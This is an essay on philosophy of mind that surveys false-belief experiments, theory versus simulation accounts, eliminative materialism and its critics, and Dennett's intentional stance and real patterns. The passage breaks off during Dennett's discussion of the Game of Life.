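In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published what is now the standard test of whether children understand belief. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Maxi's belief has to be false, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the chocolate is. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. In later versions of the task, most children pass at around four.

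Perner took this to show that younger children don't yet understand that people act on how they represent things, even when they represent them wrongly. On his account, children acquire a new concept, as they might in learning a theory. A simulationist would say that they learn to set their own knowledge aside. On this view, the three-year-old pretends to be Maxi but can't keep her knowledge of where the chocolate is out of the pretence, so she points to the green cupboard. Both accounts fit the ages at which children fail and pass the test. Adults also tend to attribute their own knowledge to other people, as you would expect if they simulate others without fully setting aside what they know themselves. But a theorist would expect this too, if the theory includes the assumption that others believe what is true unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

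If young children can't keep their own beliefs and desires out of the pretence, they should also make mistakes about other people's desires. In one study, three-year-olds competed at a puzzle against a puppet called Fat Cat, who needed a card of a different colour, and they often said that he wanted the colour they needed. Steglich-Petersen and Michael report, however, that Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues simplified the game and found that three-year-olds were much better at attributing conflicting desires than false beliefs. A simulationist has to explain why it is easier to pretend to want something you don't want than to pretend to believe something you know is false. A theorist can explain the difference more easily, though this doesn't refute simulationism, by saying that children learn the part of the theory about desires first.

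Researchers then began to ask whether children knew more than they could say. In a 1994 study, Wendy Clements and Perner found that 90% of children between about three and four and a half looked first to the place where a character wrongly believed an object was, but only 45% gave that answer aloud. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported a similar sensitivity at 15 months. When a woman had not seen an object being moved, infants looked longer if she went to its new location than if she went to its old one, apparently because they expected her to go to the old one. Victoria Southgate and her colleagues reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked in advance to where someone with a false belief would search.

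If these results hold, they count against Hutto's view, since a 15-month-old hasn't heard many stories. They don't help us choose between theory and simulation, because infants could be born with either. Infants might also have neither. Steglich-Petersen and Michael list several other possible explanations of the results, such as infants using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, or reacting to colours and movements that are new to them. Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose that infants track where a person last encountered an object, without representing what the person believes.

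But many of the results have not held up. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 children aged 25 months and found no sign that they used other people's beliefs to anticipate their actions. Even in a warm-up trial, only 54% of the children looked to the correct place. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 28 of 58 children looked first at the correct door, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

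The largest study so far is *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the ManyBabies 2 collaboration with data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Zimmer (2025), who worked on the study, describes its design in her dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. In an animated film, one character runs through a forked tunnel, hides in a box at one exit and then moves to a box at the other. In one version, the character chasing it sees it move to the second box. In the other, the chaser is away the whole time and doesn't know where it is. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds while an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer looks at.

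Adults looked at the two exits differently depending on whether the chaser knew where the other character was. Toddlers tended to look towards that character's actual hiding place in both cases, and they did so more when the chaser did not know it, which nobody had predicted. The toddlers had anticipated the chaser's movements in the simpler warm-up trials, so they could follow the chase.

A simulationist might say that the toddlers were attributing their own knowledge to the chaser, but this doesn't explain why they did it more when the chaser was ignorant. The researchers don't claim that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance, since the task may have failed to reveal the ability. They left false beliefs for a later study. The adults' looking shows that they keep track of what others know without being asked to, but they might do this by theory, by simulation or by a rule about who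 saw what. The infant studies are therefore weaker evidence against Hutto than they seemed fifteen years ago, but they don't settle how anyone understands a belief.

### Do we think of beliefs as causes inside people?

Curry finds no good evidence that ordinary people regard beliefs as inner causes. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ned Hall between what produces an event and what the event depends on. A stone that hits a window produces the break. If a plant dies because nobody watered it, the death depends on the neglect, but the neglect did not produce it. Curry grants that people think actions depend on beliefs, but he doubts that they think beliefs produce actions.

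Bertram Malle found that the more intentional an action seems, the more people explain it by reasons, whereas they explain accidents by mere causes. Wellman's laboratory found a similar division in preschoolers, who gave psychological explanations for nearly all intended actions and physical ones for movements with a physical cause. In an experiment by Tania Lombrozo, an outcome depended on the intentional acts of two people, but only one of them transmitted anything to it, such as a push. Participants rated the two about equally as causes.

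These findings fit Curry's view, but they aren't strong evidence against the alternative. Malle and Wellman both think that people also take reasons to be causes, and Curry objects that they cite Davidson for this rather than data. Lombrozo's participants rated people as causes of an outcome, not beliefs as causes of an action. Curry himself says that no experiment on belief attribution set out to test whether people regard beliefs as inner causes, and he doesn't claim to have shown that they don't.

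Curry also has to answer Davidson's question about which reason a person acted on. The woman on the sofa in the earlier example wanted both a beer and an escape from the man talking to her. Following Ryle, Curry says that the puzzle arises because we have underdescribed the action. A hungry walk to the fridge and a greedy one are different actions even if they look identical on film, and presumably so are a thirsty walk and an escaping one. But Davidson can ask what makes hers an escaping walk. Curry could answer that she wouldn't have gone if the conversation had been better. That answer fails if her thirst would have got her up at the same moment anyway. The walk then didn't depend on her wish to escape, though the wish may still have been why she went. This case is easier to make sense of if one of the desires produced the walk.

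Even if Curry is right, people could still have an implicit theory. It would be about patterns in what people do, think and feel, and it would contain less about the inside of the head than Lewis supposed.

Bennett explains how such a theory could do more than describe. He sets aside whether beliefs and desires are causes and asks whether a generalisation could have supported a prediction. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, which happen to be all the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. Joe has a different reason for hating each one, so although he hates the cities with ward systems, we have no reason to expect him to hate the next one he encounters. Similarly, an animal might contain dozens of mechanisms that each help it catch rabbits in a different way. If they had come together by accident, "it wants rabbits" would sum up what we had seen the animal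 do without explaining any of it.

Evolution can rule out the accident. If the animal's ancestors passed on these mechanisms because the mechanisms helped them catch rabbits, the animal probably has others that we haven't seen yet. Learning can also rule it out, because an animal that is after rabbits and learns from experience will probably find new ways to get them. Bennett argues that either is enough on its own, and that a designer who put the mechanisms in for that purpose could take the place of evolution. So "it wanted a beer" could explain what a household robot did, if its makers built in many different mechanisms for the purpose of getting beer.

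Bennett avoids saying that the desire itself is one of the causes, but he still needs a single causal explanation of why the creature has so many mechanisms that serve one goal. His account also doesn't identify which of the woman's two desires led her to go to the fridge, since both would have supported the prediction that she would go.

### Minds unlike ours

If you predict what another creature will do by running its beliefs and desires through your own mind, you have less reason to trust the prediction the less its mind resembles yours. Someone who uses a theory instead seems better off, because she can say that any creature whose states play the roles folk psychology gives to beliefs and desires will tend to do what it believes will get it what it wants. That could be true of something with no brain at all.

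But the theorist learned her generalisations from humans. Before she applies them to an octopus, she needs evidence that they hold for it, and the stranger the animal, the more evidence she needs. She also has to work out what the octopus will conclude from what it sees. Heal doubts that anyone has a theory of what is relevant to what, so the theorist will probably fall back on what *she* would conclude.

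Simulation can succeed even when the thing you are simulating works very differently from you. Suppose a chair blocks the robot's way to the fridge. You imagine being in the hall, decide you would go round through the dining room, and predict that the robot will do the same. You will often be right, because there are few routes to the fridge and the robot's makers designed it to find one. You will be wrong if the robot turns back to recharge. Next time you can correct for that by pretending to want a full battery, but then you are using a small piece of theory that you have learned about robots.

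So theory and simulation differ less than they first appear to, though a theorist can still revise her generalisations, while a simulator can only change what she pretends. Bennett gives an example where this matters. When a monkey gives its leopard call, does it want the others to believe that there is a leopard, or does it just want them to climb a tree? If you imagine being the monkey, you will probably want to inform the others, because that is what a person would want.

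Bennett would look instead at what the occasions for the call have in common. If the monkey calls whenever it has evidence that calling will get the others into the trees, or keep them there, we need not suppose that it thinks about their beliefs. We would need to suppose this only if the occasions had nothing simpler in common, and he doubts that we will ever find a nonhuman animal that meets this condition. His method still depends on knowing what counts as evidence for the monkey. He warns that situations may seem to us to have nothing in common except signs that another animal is frightened, when the creature we are watching is responding to a single smell.

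## Could it turn out that nobody has beliefs and desires?

People agree that they have beliefs and desires, whether they understand one another by using a theory or by imagining themselves in another's place. Eliminativism is the view that they may be wrong, because folk psychology is a false theory. Its best-known defence is Churchland's (1981) *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He thinks beliefs and desires may turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from things when they burned.

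Churchland points out that common sense has contained false theories before. People once found it obvious that a moving object stops unless something keeps pushing it, and they thought they could see the heavens turn around us once a day. He thinks we could be just as wrong when we look inward and feel certain that we have beliefs, because we describe what we find in the terms of a theory we learned.

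He also thinks folk psychology has the same form as a theory in physics. Compare two laws:

- For any x, m and f: if x has mass m and a net force f acts on it, x accelerates at f/m.
- For any x and p: if x fears that p, then x desires that not-p.

The physical law covers all values of m and f, and it uses division, a relation between numbers. In the same way, the psychological law covers every content p, and it uses negation, a relation between contents. If folk psychology consists of laws like this, it makes claims about the world that could be false.

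### A theory that explains too little

Churchland grants that ordinary people predict one another remarkably well. His complaint is about everything else that goes on in a mind. Folk psychology can't explain why we spend a third of our lives asleep, what goes wrong in mental illness, how memory finds the relevant fact so fast, or how someone catches a ball on the run. He thinks learning is a special embarrassment. If learning consists of storing and rearranging beliefs, then a baby would need to know how to do that before it could learn anything, yet this is a skill that the baby has to learn too. (He notes that Jerry Fodor avoids the problem by holding that thought has a language-like form from birth.)

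Churchland also thinks the history of the theory counts against it. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and they meant it literally. Over the last two or three thousand years they have stopped explaining anything this way except people and the higher animals. Churchland says we are hardly better at explaining even their behaviour in these terms than Sophocles was.

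But he thinks folk psychology does worst when we compare it with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings, and nobody has found a place in it for beliefs. He compares this to how alchemy must have looked while chemistry was taking shape. He concludes only that we should take the possibility of elimination seriously, though people sometimes attribute a stronger claim to him.

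Horgan and Woodward reply to each of these complaints. They see no reason why a theory that people use to explain actions should also explain sleep or catching a ball. Our guesses about what a theory should cover are often wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists used the same factors to explain how metals form compounds and why they shine. Lavoisier's chemistry, which replaced the phlogiston theory, dealt only with compounds, and critics complained that it did not explain the shine. A demand like Churchland's would have counted against the theory that turned out to be better.

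On the lack of progress, they suggest that folk psychology has changed a little. Two centuries ago, Europeans probably explained conduct more often by fixed character traits, whereas people now refer more often to circumstances and unconscious motives. Their better point is that people use folk psychology to learn such things as why somebody left the party, not to discover new laws. People have judged for thousands of years that rocks break pots and that camels die for lack of water, and nobody doubts these judgements just because they haven't advanced.

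Churchland could answer that physics and physiology have since explained why rocks break pots and camels need water, while nothing has done this for beliefs. His argument then depends heavily on his complaint about the rest of science. Horgan and Woodward agree that neuroscience is unlikely to contain a neat equivalent for "wants a beer", but they deny that one is needed. They point to Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, the view that each particular mental event is a neural event, though no laws connect the mental types with the neural types. The woman's wanting a beer tonight might be one sort of brain event and her wanting one next week another, but both would exist and could send her to the fridge.

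Churchland doesn't discuss this possibility, and his critics are right that he must rule it out to infer "probably false" from "irreducible". But they offer only a possibility. Nobody could rescue witchcraft by proposing that each spell is identical to some physical event. We would first need a reason to think there were any spells, and we need the same kind of reason to think there are desires.

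### One belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, offer a more specific argument. They begin by admitting that a bad theory can be about real things. Ptolemy was very wrong about the planets, but Copernicus didn't show that there were no planets. To show that something doesn't exist, we need a better theory that contains nothing we could plausibly identify with it. They accept that deciding when this has happened takes judgement.

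They then pick out a feature of beliefs, propositional modularity, that a better theory might lack. On the everyday view, beliefs are separate states with contents, and each can have effects while others have none. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The woman with two reasons to leave the sofa may have got up for only one of them. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. When the butler says that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train, Clouseau concludes that he is lying. We assume that Clouseau could have reached this conclusion from his belief about the train, without using his belief about the hotel.

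Many psychological models of memory, like folk psychology, treat beliefs as separate items. One well-known type is a diagram with a separate node for each fact, so a researcher can delete "cats have paws" and leave everything else alone. Ramsey and colleagues instead built a small neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded 16 sentences as strings of ones and zeros. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They trained the network by adjusting the strengths of its connections until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the training sentences.

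The network has stored the information that dogs have fur, but not in any one place. Each sentence depends on many connections, which also help with many other sentences. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", differs from the first throughout, and none of the differences is the extra belief. Other networks could store "Dogs have fur" too, and a connectionist (someone who models the mind with such networks) would find no common feature to group them by. Yet ordinary people treat those who believe that dogs have fur as a group they can generalise about.

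Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like this, and if such networks describe thinking itself rather than just the machinery underneath it, then there are no beliefs. They don't claim that memory does work like this. They call their own networks tiny toys, and they say that someone who is sure there are beliefs can use the argument in reverse, as a reason to reject the networks. They also concede that a network might contain separate codes for its sentences that nobody has noticed, and that finding them would seriously undermine the argument. But they think critics have to show that such codes are likely to exist.

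Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested another reply. The belief that dogs have fur may be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity when it receives that sentence. A disposition lasts when it isn't in use, as a belief should. Ramsey and colleagues accept that it lasts but say it isn't separate enough. The same connections underlie all the dispositions, so in their view it makes no sense to say that one was active while another was idle.

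### Filling the roles

Jackson and Pettit accept what the eliminativists say about folk psychology being a theory, and use it to defend beliefs and desires. Their argument has two premises:

1. If someone is in states that fill the folk roles of belief and desire, then they have beliefs and desires.
2. We are sometimes in states that fill those roles.

It follows that we have beliefs and desires. Premise one comes from commonsense functionalism. Premise two is a claim about what people are like, and it could be false. Horgan and Woodward distinguish two parts of folk psychology. One is a set of principles about what people do *if* they have certain beliefs and desires, and these could be true even if nobody had any. The other is the claim that people do have them, which the argument needs premise two to support because the principles don't establish it.

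Jackson and Pettit think we can find out whether premise two is true without looking inside people's heads. They draw a comparison with a pocket calculator. If it gives the right sum for any two numbers you enter, it must store those numbers in some way. You can know this without opening the calculator or knowing whether it stores them in binary or in some other form.

The same reasoning works for people. Suppose you tell one friend that Saturday's party is at Anna's house and another that it is at Ben's. On Saturday they go to different houses. Something in each of them must have retained what you said for several days and then guided them when they wanted to go to the party. If you had told them on Friday that the party was off, they would have stayed at home. So each friend has something in them that lasts, can be changed by what they hear, and affects what they do depending on what they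 want. This is a large part of what people ordinarily expect of a belief.

Churchland suggests that we use folk psychology selectively and force our interpretations to fit, which could explain much of its success. If the woman stays on the sofa, we say she can't have wanted a beer very much, so the theory never seems to fail. This is a fair warning about explanations people give after the event. It has less force against predictions they make beforehand, and you could have written down on Monday which friend would go to which house.

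Premise two is false for the Taj Mahal, because telling it where the party is won't change what it does on Saturday. This bears on Churchland's complaint that a functionalist could have defended any folklore, however wild the inner states it described. Suppose our folklore had said that people avoid whatever they believe will get them what they want. We could still have defined "belief" and "desire" by those roles, but nothing in us would have filled them, so the argument would have failed for us too.

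Like Lewis's definitions, premise two leaves open what fills the roles, though Jackson and Pettit would not accept a receiver through which Martians control the body. The evidence for premise two is therefore unusually strong, because most of the surprises that neuroscience might bring would be about what fills the roles. Some discoveries would still refute it. Horgan and Woodward mention that a radical form of B. F. Skinner's behaviourism might have turned out to be the correct psychology. Premise two would then be false, because we could explain all behaviour by past rewards and present stimuli, without inner states that combine as beliefs and desires do.

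### Coffee and newspapers

The neural networks also pose a problem for the argument. If the folk roles require a separate inner state for each belief, and our brains contain no such states, we don't fill the roles. Jackson and Pettit deny that the roles require this. In a version of their coffee example, a man walks into a café because he wants coffee and believes the café sells it. He also believes there are newspapers inside and would quite like to read one, but that isn't why he goes in.

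In everyday explanation, we assume that these two beliefs had different effects, but we don't have to assume that they were in different parts of his brain. He would have walked past if he had thought the coffee machine was broken, but he would still have gone in if he had thought the newspapers were gone. Both could be true even if his brain stored everything he knew about the café in one tangled state. Similarly, a street map has no separate patch of ink for the fact that the café is north of the station, and moving the café would change dozens of such facts at once. You can still use that one fact to find your way and ignore the others.

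In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) defends a similar position, which she calls minimalist. On her reading, folk psychology contains so few claims about the inner workings of the mind that it is compatible even with radical connectionism.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief causes an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it. This test works for someone who sees a car crash and phones for help. She wouldn't have phoned without the belief that there had been a crash, and her belief that cats have fur makes no difference. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails when the agent has a backup reason. The man might have gone in for the newspapers if the coffee machine had been broken, and the woman's thirst would have got her off the sofa anyway. If Clouseau hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered that the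 hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion.

A functionalist can look at more than whether Clouseau would have reached the conclusion. If he had relied on his belief about the hotel, he would probably have thought about the hotel first and accused the butler in different words. The network that judged sentences about dogs and fish couldn't differ in this way, because it takes in one sentence, puts out one verdict, and never gets from one belief to another. That also makes it a poor model of Clouseau. In a network that reached its conclusion in several steps, information about the hotel might affect one step on Monday and none on Tuesday, even if the same connections stored everything. Ramsey and colleagues haven't shown that this is impossible, so their argument is weaker than it looks against thinkers who reason in several steps. If some networks can't provide a difference of this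 kind, the objection still applies to those networks.

### What if neuroscience predicts us better?

Folk psychology often gets people wrong, and neuroscience may one day do much better, but Jackson and Pettit argue that this is no reason to drop beliefs and desires. They compare the case to altitude and climate. You can't predict a town's climate very well from its altitude, because climate also depends on distance from the sea and the equator. Altitude is still real, and it still affects climate. Likewise, the woman's desire for a beer can be one of the things that got her off the sofa, even if we would often be wrong to predict that someone who wants a beer will walk to the fridge.

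In their other example, Jackson and Pettit imagine a complete rival to the ordinary laws of temperature and pressure, a "super kinetic theory" of gases. We can think of it as a theory that follows every molecule and so predicts everything a gas will do, including details that the ordinary laws miss. Gases would still have a temperature, because it would be part of the theory's account of how the molecules move, whether or not anyone used the word. They likewise expect a completed neuroscience to explain fully why we do what we do, with beliefs and desires as part of what it describes.

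But the theory of molecular motion, which kept temperature, got rid of caloric, a fluid that scientists had once supposed to be heat. Temperature survived because something about the molecules does what temperature was supposed to do, while caloric was dropped because no fluid did what it was supposed to do. An eliminativist will therefore ask why beliefs are like temperature rather than caloric, and the new theory's better predictions can't settle that.

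Churchland distrusts the way functionalists defend beliefs, because the same move would have saved theories that deserved to be abandoned. His main example is alchemy. Alchemists thought that substances owed their properties to spirits, and that the spirit of mercury made metals shine and melt. An alchemist who learned about modern chemistry could keep his theory by saying that having the spirit of mercury is really a functional state. A thing would be in that state if it reflected light, melted when heated and combined with other things in the same state, whatever its atoms were like. Churchland says that someone could defend phlogiston in the same way, by defining "highly phlogisticated" by what a thing is disposed to do.

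Jackson and Pettit reply that the cases differ, because folk psychology is a purely functional theory and the theory of phlogiston wasn't. Chemists who said that wood contained phlogiston meant that it contained a substance which left when the wood burned. In fact, burning things take in oxygen, and no such substance leaves them. A chemist could have kept the word by redefining phlogiston as whatever makes things flammable, but "wood contains phlogiston" would then have meant only that wood is flammable, and he would have given up most of his original claim. Someone who says that the woman wanted a beer has never claimed that her desire is made of anything in particular, so a functionalist can define desire by its role without giving up any of what was said.

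This is a good reply if folk psychology is purely functional. To resist it, Churchland has to deny premise two, and he does. He allows that what matters in a thinking system may be its functional organisation, but he expects the true organisation to be as unlike folk psychology as chemistry is unlike alchemy. His remarks about sleep and memory don't much support this denial, because they concern things that the folk roles leave out, and the friends who turned up at the right houses count against it.

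### Is a belief like gold?

The more doubtful premise is that filling the folk role is enough to make a state a belief. An alchemist might make a yellow metal that shone and melted much as gold does, but it wouldn't be gold unless it had the right atoms. Anything that holds a door open, however, can be a doorstop. Jackson and Pettit need beliefs to be like doorstops. Churchland suspects that intelligence is more like gold, and that someone who copied its outward signs might fail to produce the real thing.

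You don't have to be an eliminativist to share this suspicion. Stich quotes William Lycan, who thinks that "belief" refers to a natural kind that we only dimly understand and that a mature psychology will identify. Lycan is quite sure that there are beliefs, but he would give up large parts of what common sense tells us about them and say we had been wrong about their nature. If he is right, something could fill the folk roles without belonging to the kind, and premise one is false.

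Others would add requirements to these roles. Clark requires that a true believer grasp the concepts in its beliefs and have a conscious mental life. Ramsey and colleagues would add that beliefs must be separate states. Each addition makes it more plausible that whatever fills the roles has beliefs, but it also adds a condition that we might not meet. Jackson and Pettit need a single list of requirements that is strict enough to support premise one without making premise two implausible. It isn't obvious that everyday practice picks out such a list.

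They would leave the decision to that practice, since "belief" is an ordinary word and its users fix what it means. But people have used the word almost entirely about one another, and in people the roles and whatever fills them always occur together, so nobody had to decide which of the two mattered. If we described an unusual creature to a thousand people and asked whether it had beliefs, they might well disagree, and some might change their minds after a conversation.

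Stich came to doubt that anything settles whether beliefs exist. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything our theory says about them, a handful of mistakes in the theory would be enough to show that there are no beliefs. By the same standard, most of what science now describes wouldn't exist either. If a word instead refers to whatever kind of thing people were in contact with when they began to use it, however wrong they were about it, it is hard to say why phlogiston isn't just oxygen under an old name. With Ramsey and Garon, Stich had hoped for an account between these two. He later decided that no theory of reference is the correct one for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is therefore very likely neither true nor false.

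If he is right, Jackson and Pettit can't claim premise one as a fact about what "belief" means. But they would still have premise two, which rules out most of what is alarming in eliminativism. Something in the woman registered that there was beer in the fridge, something else inclined her to get one, and together they caused her to go to the kitchen. An eliminativist who accepts all this and still denies that she wanted a beer seems to be objecting mainly to the word "wanted".

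We are more confident that people have beliefs than we are of any theory about what beliefs are, so if a theory implied that we had none, most of us would change the theory. We have no such confidence about the household robot. Its engineers might show that it has states which fill the folk roles, and someone could accept this and still ask whether it wanted the beer. The answer would then depend entirely on whether filling the roles is enough for wanting something.

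## What is Dennett's intentional stance?

Daniel Dennett thought we could decide whether a robot wanted a beer without first finding out which of its inner states fill which roles. We should ask how well we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. ("Intentional" in philosophy means "about something", as a belief can be about the fridge, and not "deliberate".) His view is the best-known form of interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough from the intentional stance.

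### Playing against a computer

Dennett (1971) introduces the stance in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a woman playing chess against a computer. She could try to predict its next move in three ways.

To predict the machine's reply from the physical stance, she would need to know its exact physical state and the laws of nature. She would then trace the effects of her keystroke through every circuit until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. People do use the physical stance when something breaks, because it is the only stance from which they can predict a malfunction. For example, they use it when they say that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

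From the design stance, she would need the program but could ignore what the computer is made of. She would follow the instructions by hand to see which move they gave. We predict alarm clocks the same way, without knowing whether they run on springs or batteries. The prediction may be wrong if the machine malfunctions.

To predict a chess computer's move from the intentional stance, a player needs only the rules, the position on the board, and the assumption that the computer has the goal of winning and the information to pursue it. She works out the computer's best move and expects it to make that move. Her prediction will fail if the machine breaks down or the program plays badly. It may also fail if several moves are equally good or if she isn't a strong enough player to find the best one. But Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their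 designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance can help even when it doesn't identify a single move, because usually only about half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

She can switch between the stances without contradicting herself, using one to play the computer, another to rewrite its program and the third to repair it. At this point Dennett treated the choice of stance as practical. He thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer *really* had beliefs, since she would make the same predictions if she called them "information".

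### The recipe

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explains how to apply the stance. After deciding to treat something as a rational agent, you take three steps:

1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and what it has experienced.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs.
3. Predict that it will do what would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

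Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese on the right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. So we predict that it will go to the right. We would be astonished if mice generally did anything else, even if we knew nothing about their brains.

The rule for the first step is to attribute to the system, as beliefs, all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Relevance matters because people don't learn everything they could from what they see. A man in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but he probably won't, because he doesn't care. The rule attributes slightly too much, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special explanation,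 made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

For the second step, we start with basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and survival, and add desires for whatever the system believes will help satisfy them. Language lets us attribute much more specific desires. We could hardly think a creature wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless it told us. But language can also make desires look more exact than they are. In Dennett's joke, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett thinks that because people so often have to put their beliefs and desires into exact words, they come to imagine them as sentences stored in the head.

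The first two steps depend on each other. If a man is standing under a tree, we may infer that he believes it is raining, but only if we assume he wants to stay dry. We may also infer that he wants to stay dry, but only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett escapes the circle by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. He thinks evolution justifies this assumption, because creatures that usually got such things wrong would not have survived. He would even apply the method to the inhabitants of a distant planet, if we had reason to think natural selection had produced them.

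### Nothing more to believing

Dennett had earlier set aside the question of who really has beliefs, but *True Believers* (1981) claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

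Dennett's account seems to count far too many things as believers. He considers the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, and it does. Dennett doesn't count it as a believer, because we already knew that it wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit, so we learn nothing new from the stance.

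Dennett doesn't rule out ascribing beliefs to a thermostat. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had already defended doing so in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979). He allowed thermostats three beliefs, which are that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. McCarthy agreed that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he thought such a simple case made it easier to see what ascribing a belief involves. Dennett recommends the paper for its account of how the stance's principles apply to machines.

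Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but the device has no concept of heat. If we connected the same control mechanism to a float and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank, and with other connections it could control the speed of a train. So the most we should say is that it believes *something* is too high or too low, and that a certain action will correct this.

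Suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it a camera to recognise people huddling and shivering, a microphone so they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that the room is probably cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. We could no longer connect this device to a water tank and expect it to work. Each addition reduces the number of things its states could be about, until in practice only one interpretation is left. We then say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

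There is no point in this series at which real belief begins. Dennett places household robots between fancy thermostats and us. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett applies his single-mechanism test to Dennett's thermostat, but Dennett concludes from it only that a thermostat is a very poor example of a believer.

### What the Martians would miss

One objection to Dennett's view is that it makes belief depend on how clever the observer is. We take the intentional stance towards a chess computer because we can't work out its moves from physics. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour that way too. They would see Wall Street as a mass of particles and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that report the closing Dow Jones average. If they never needed to think of us as having beliefs, perhaps we count as having them only for observers as limited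 as we are.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real, objective pattern. Suppose they are right about every particle and predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They could still fail to see that the market would have carried on in the same way if he had placed the order with quite different movements, or if a different broker had placed it.

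Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone and hear her say that her caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing but has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. Because the human knows nothing about the junction, her success would look like magic to someone without the intentional stance.

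Dennett admits a flaw in the story, because a Martian who competes with a human is already treating her as someone with beliefs and desires. The Martian could also catch up by patiently calculating what would have happened if the broker had moved differently, and discovering that thousands of different movements lead to the same trades. But then he would have found the pattern for himself. So Dennett can fairly say that there is a pattern to find, though we still need to know what makes a pattern real and not just a convenient way of seeing things.

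### Bars in the noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, starts with six pictures, labelled A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which gives five black bars. It also added random noise, from 1% in picture D to 50% in picture F. The bars are obvious in D and still visible in E, which has 33% noise. In F they can't be seen, and nobody could tell from looking that the same program had made it.

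Dennett's test is whether we can describe the picture in less space than it takes to list every dot. A full list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. We can describe D more briefly by saying "ten black, ten white, and so on" and listing the few exceptions. If data have no pattern, nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce them, which is how the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defines randomness. A pattern is real if a shorter description exists, even if nobody ever thinks of it.

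Dennett doesn't calculate the savings, but we can if we assume the noise reverses each dot independently with probability p. According to information theory, describing the exceptions then takes at least 900 × H(p) bits on average, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The table leaves out the few bits needed to describe the bars.

| Picture | Noise | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
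| D | 1% | about 73 |
| B | 10% | about 422 |
| A and C | 25% | about 730 |
| E | 33% | about 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

Listing the exceptions wouldn't save this much. It takes ten bits to identify one dot out of 900, so listing the ninety or so exceptions in B would use up all 900 bits. But a better code does save space, and Dennett requires only that some shorter description exists. By this standard the bars in E are real, though only just, and those in F are not.

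His next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly.

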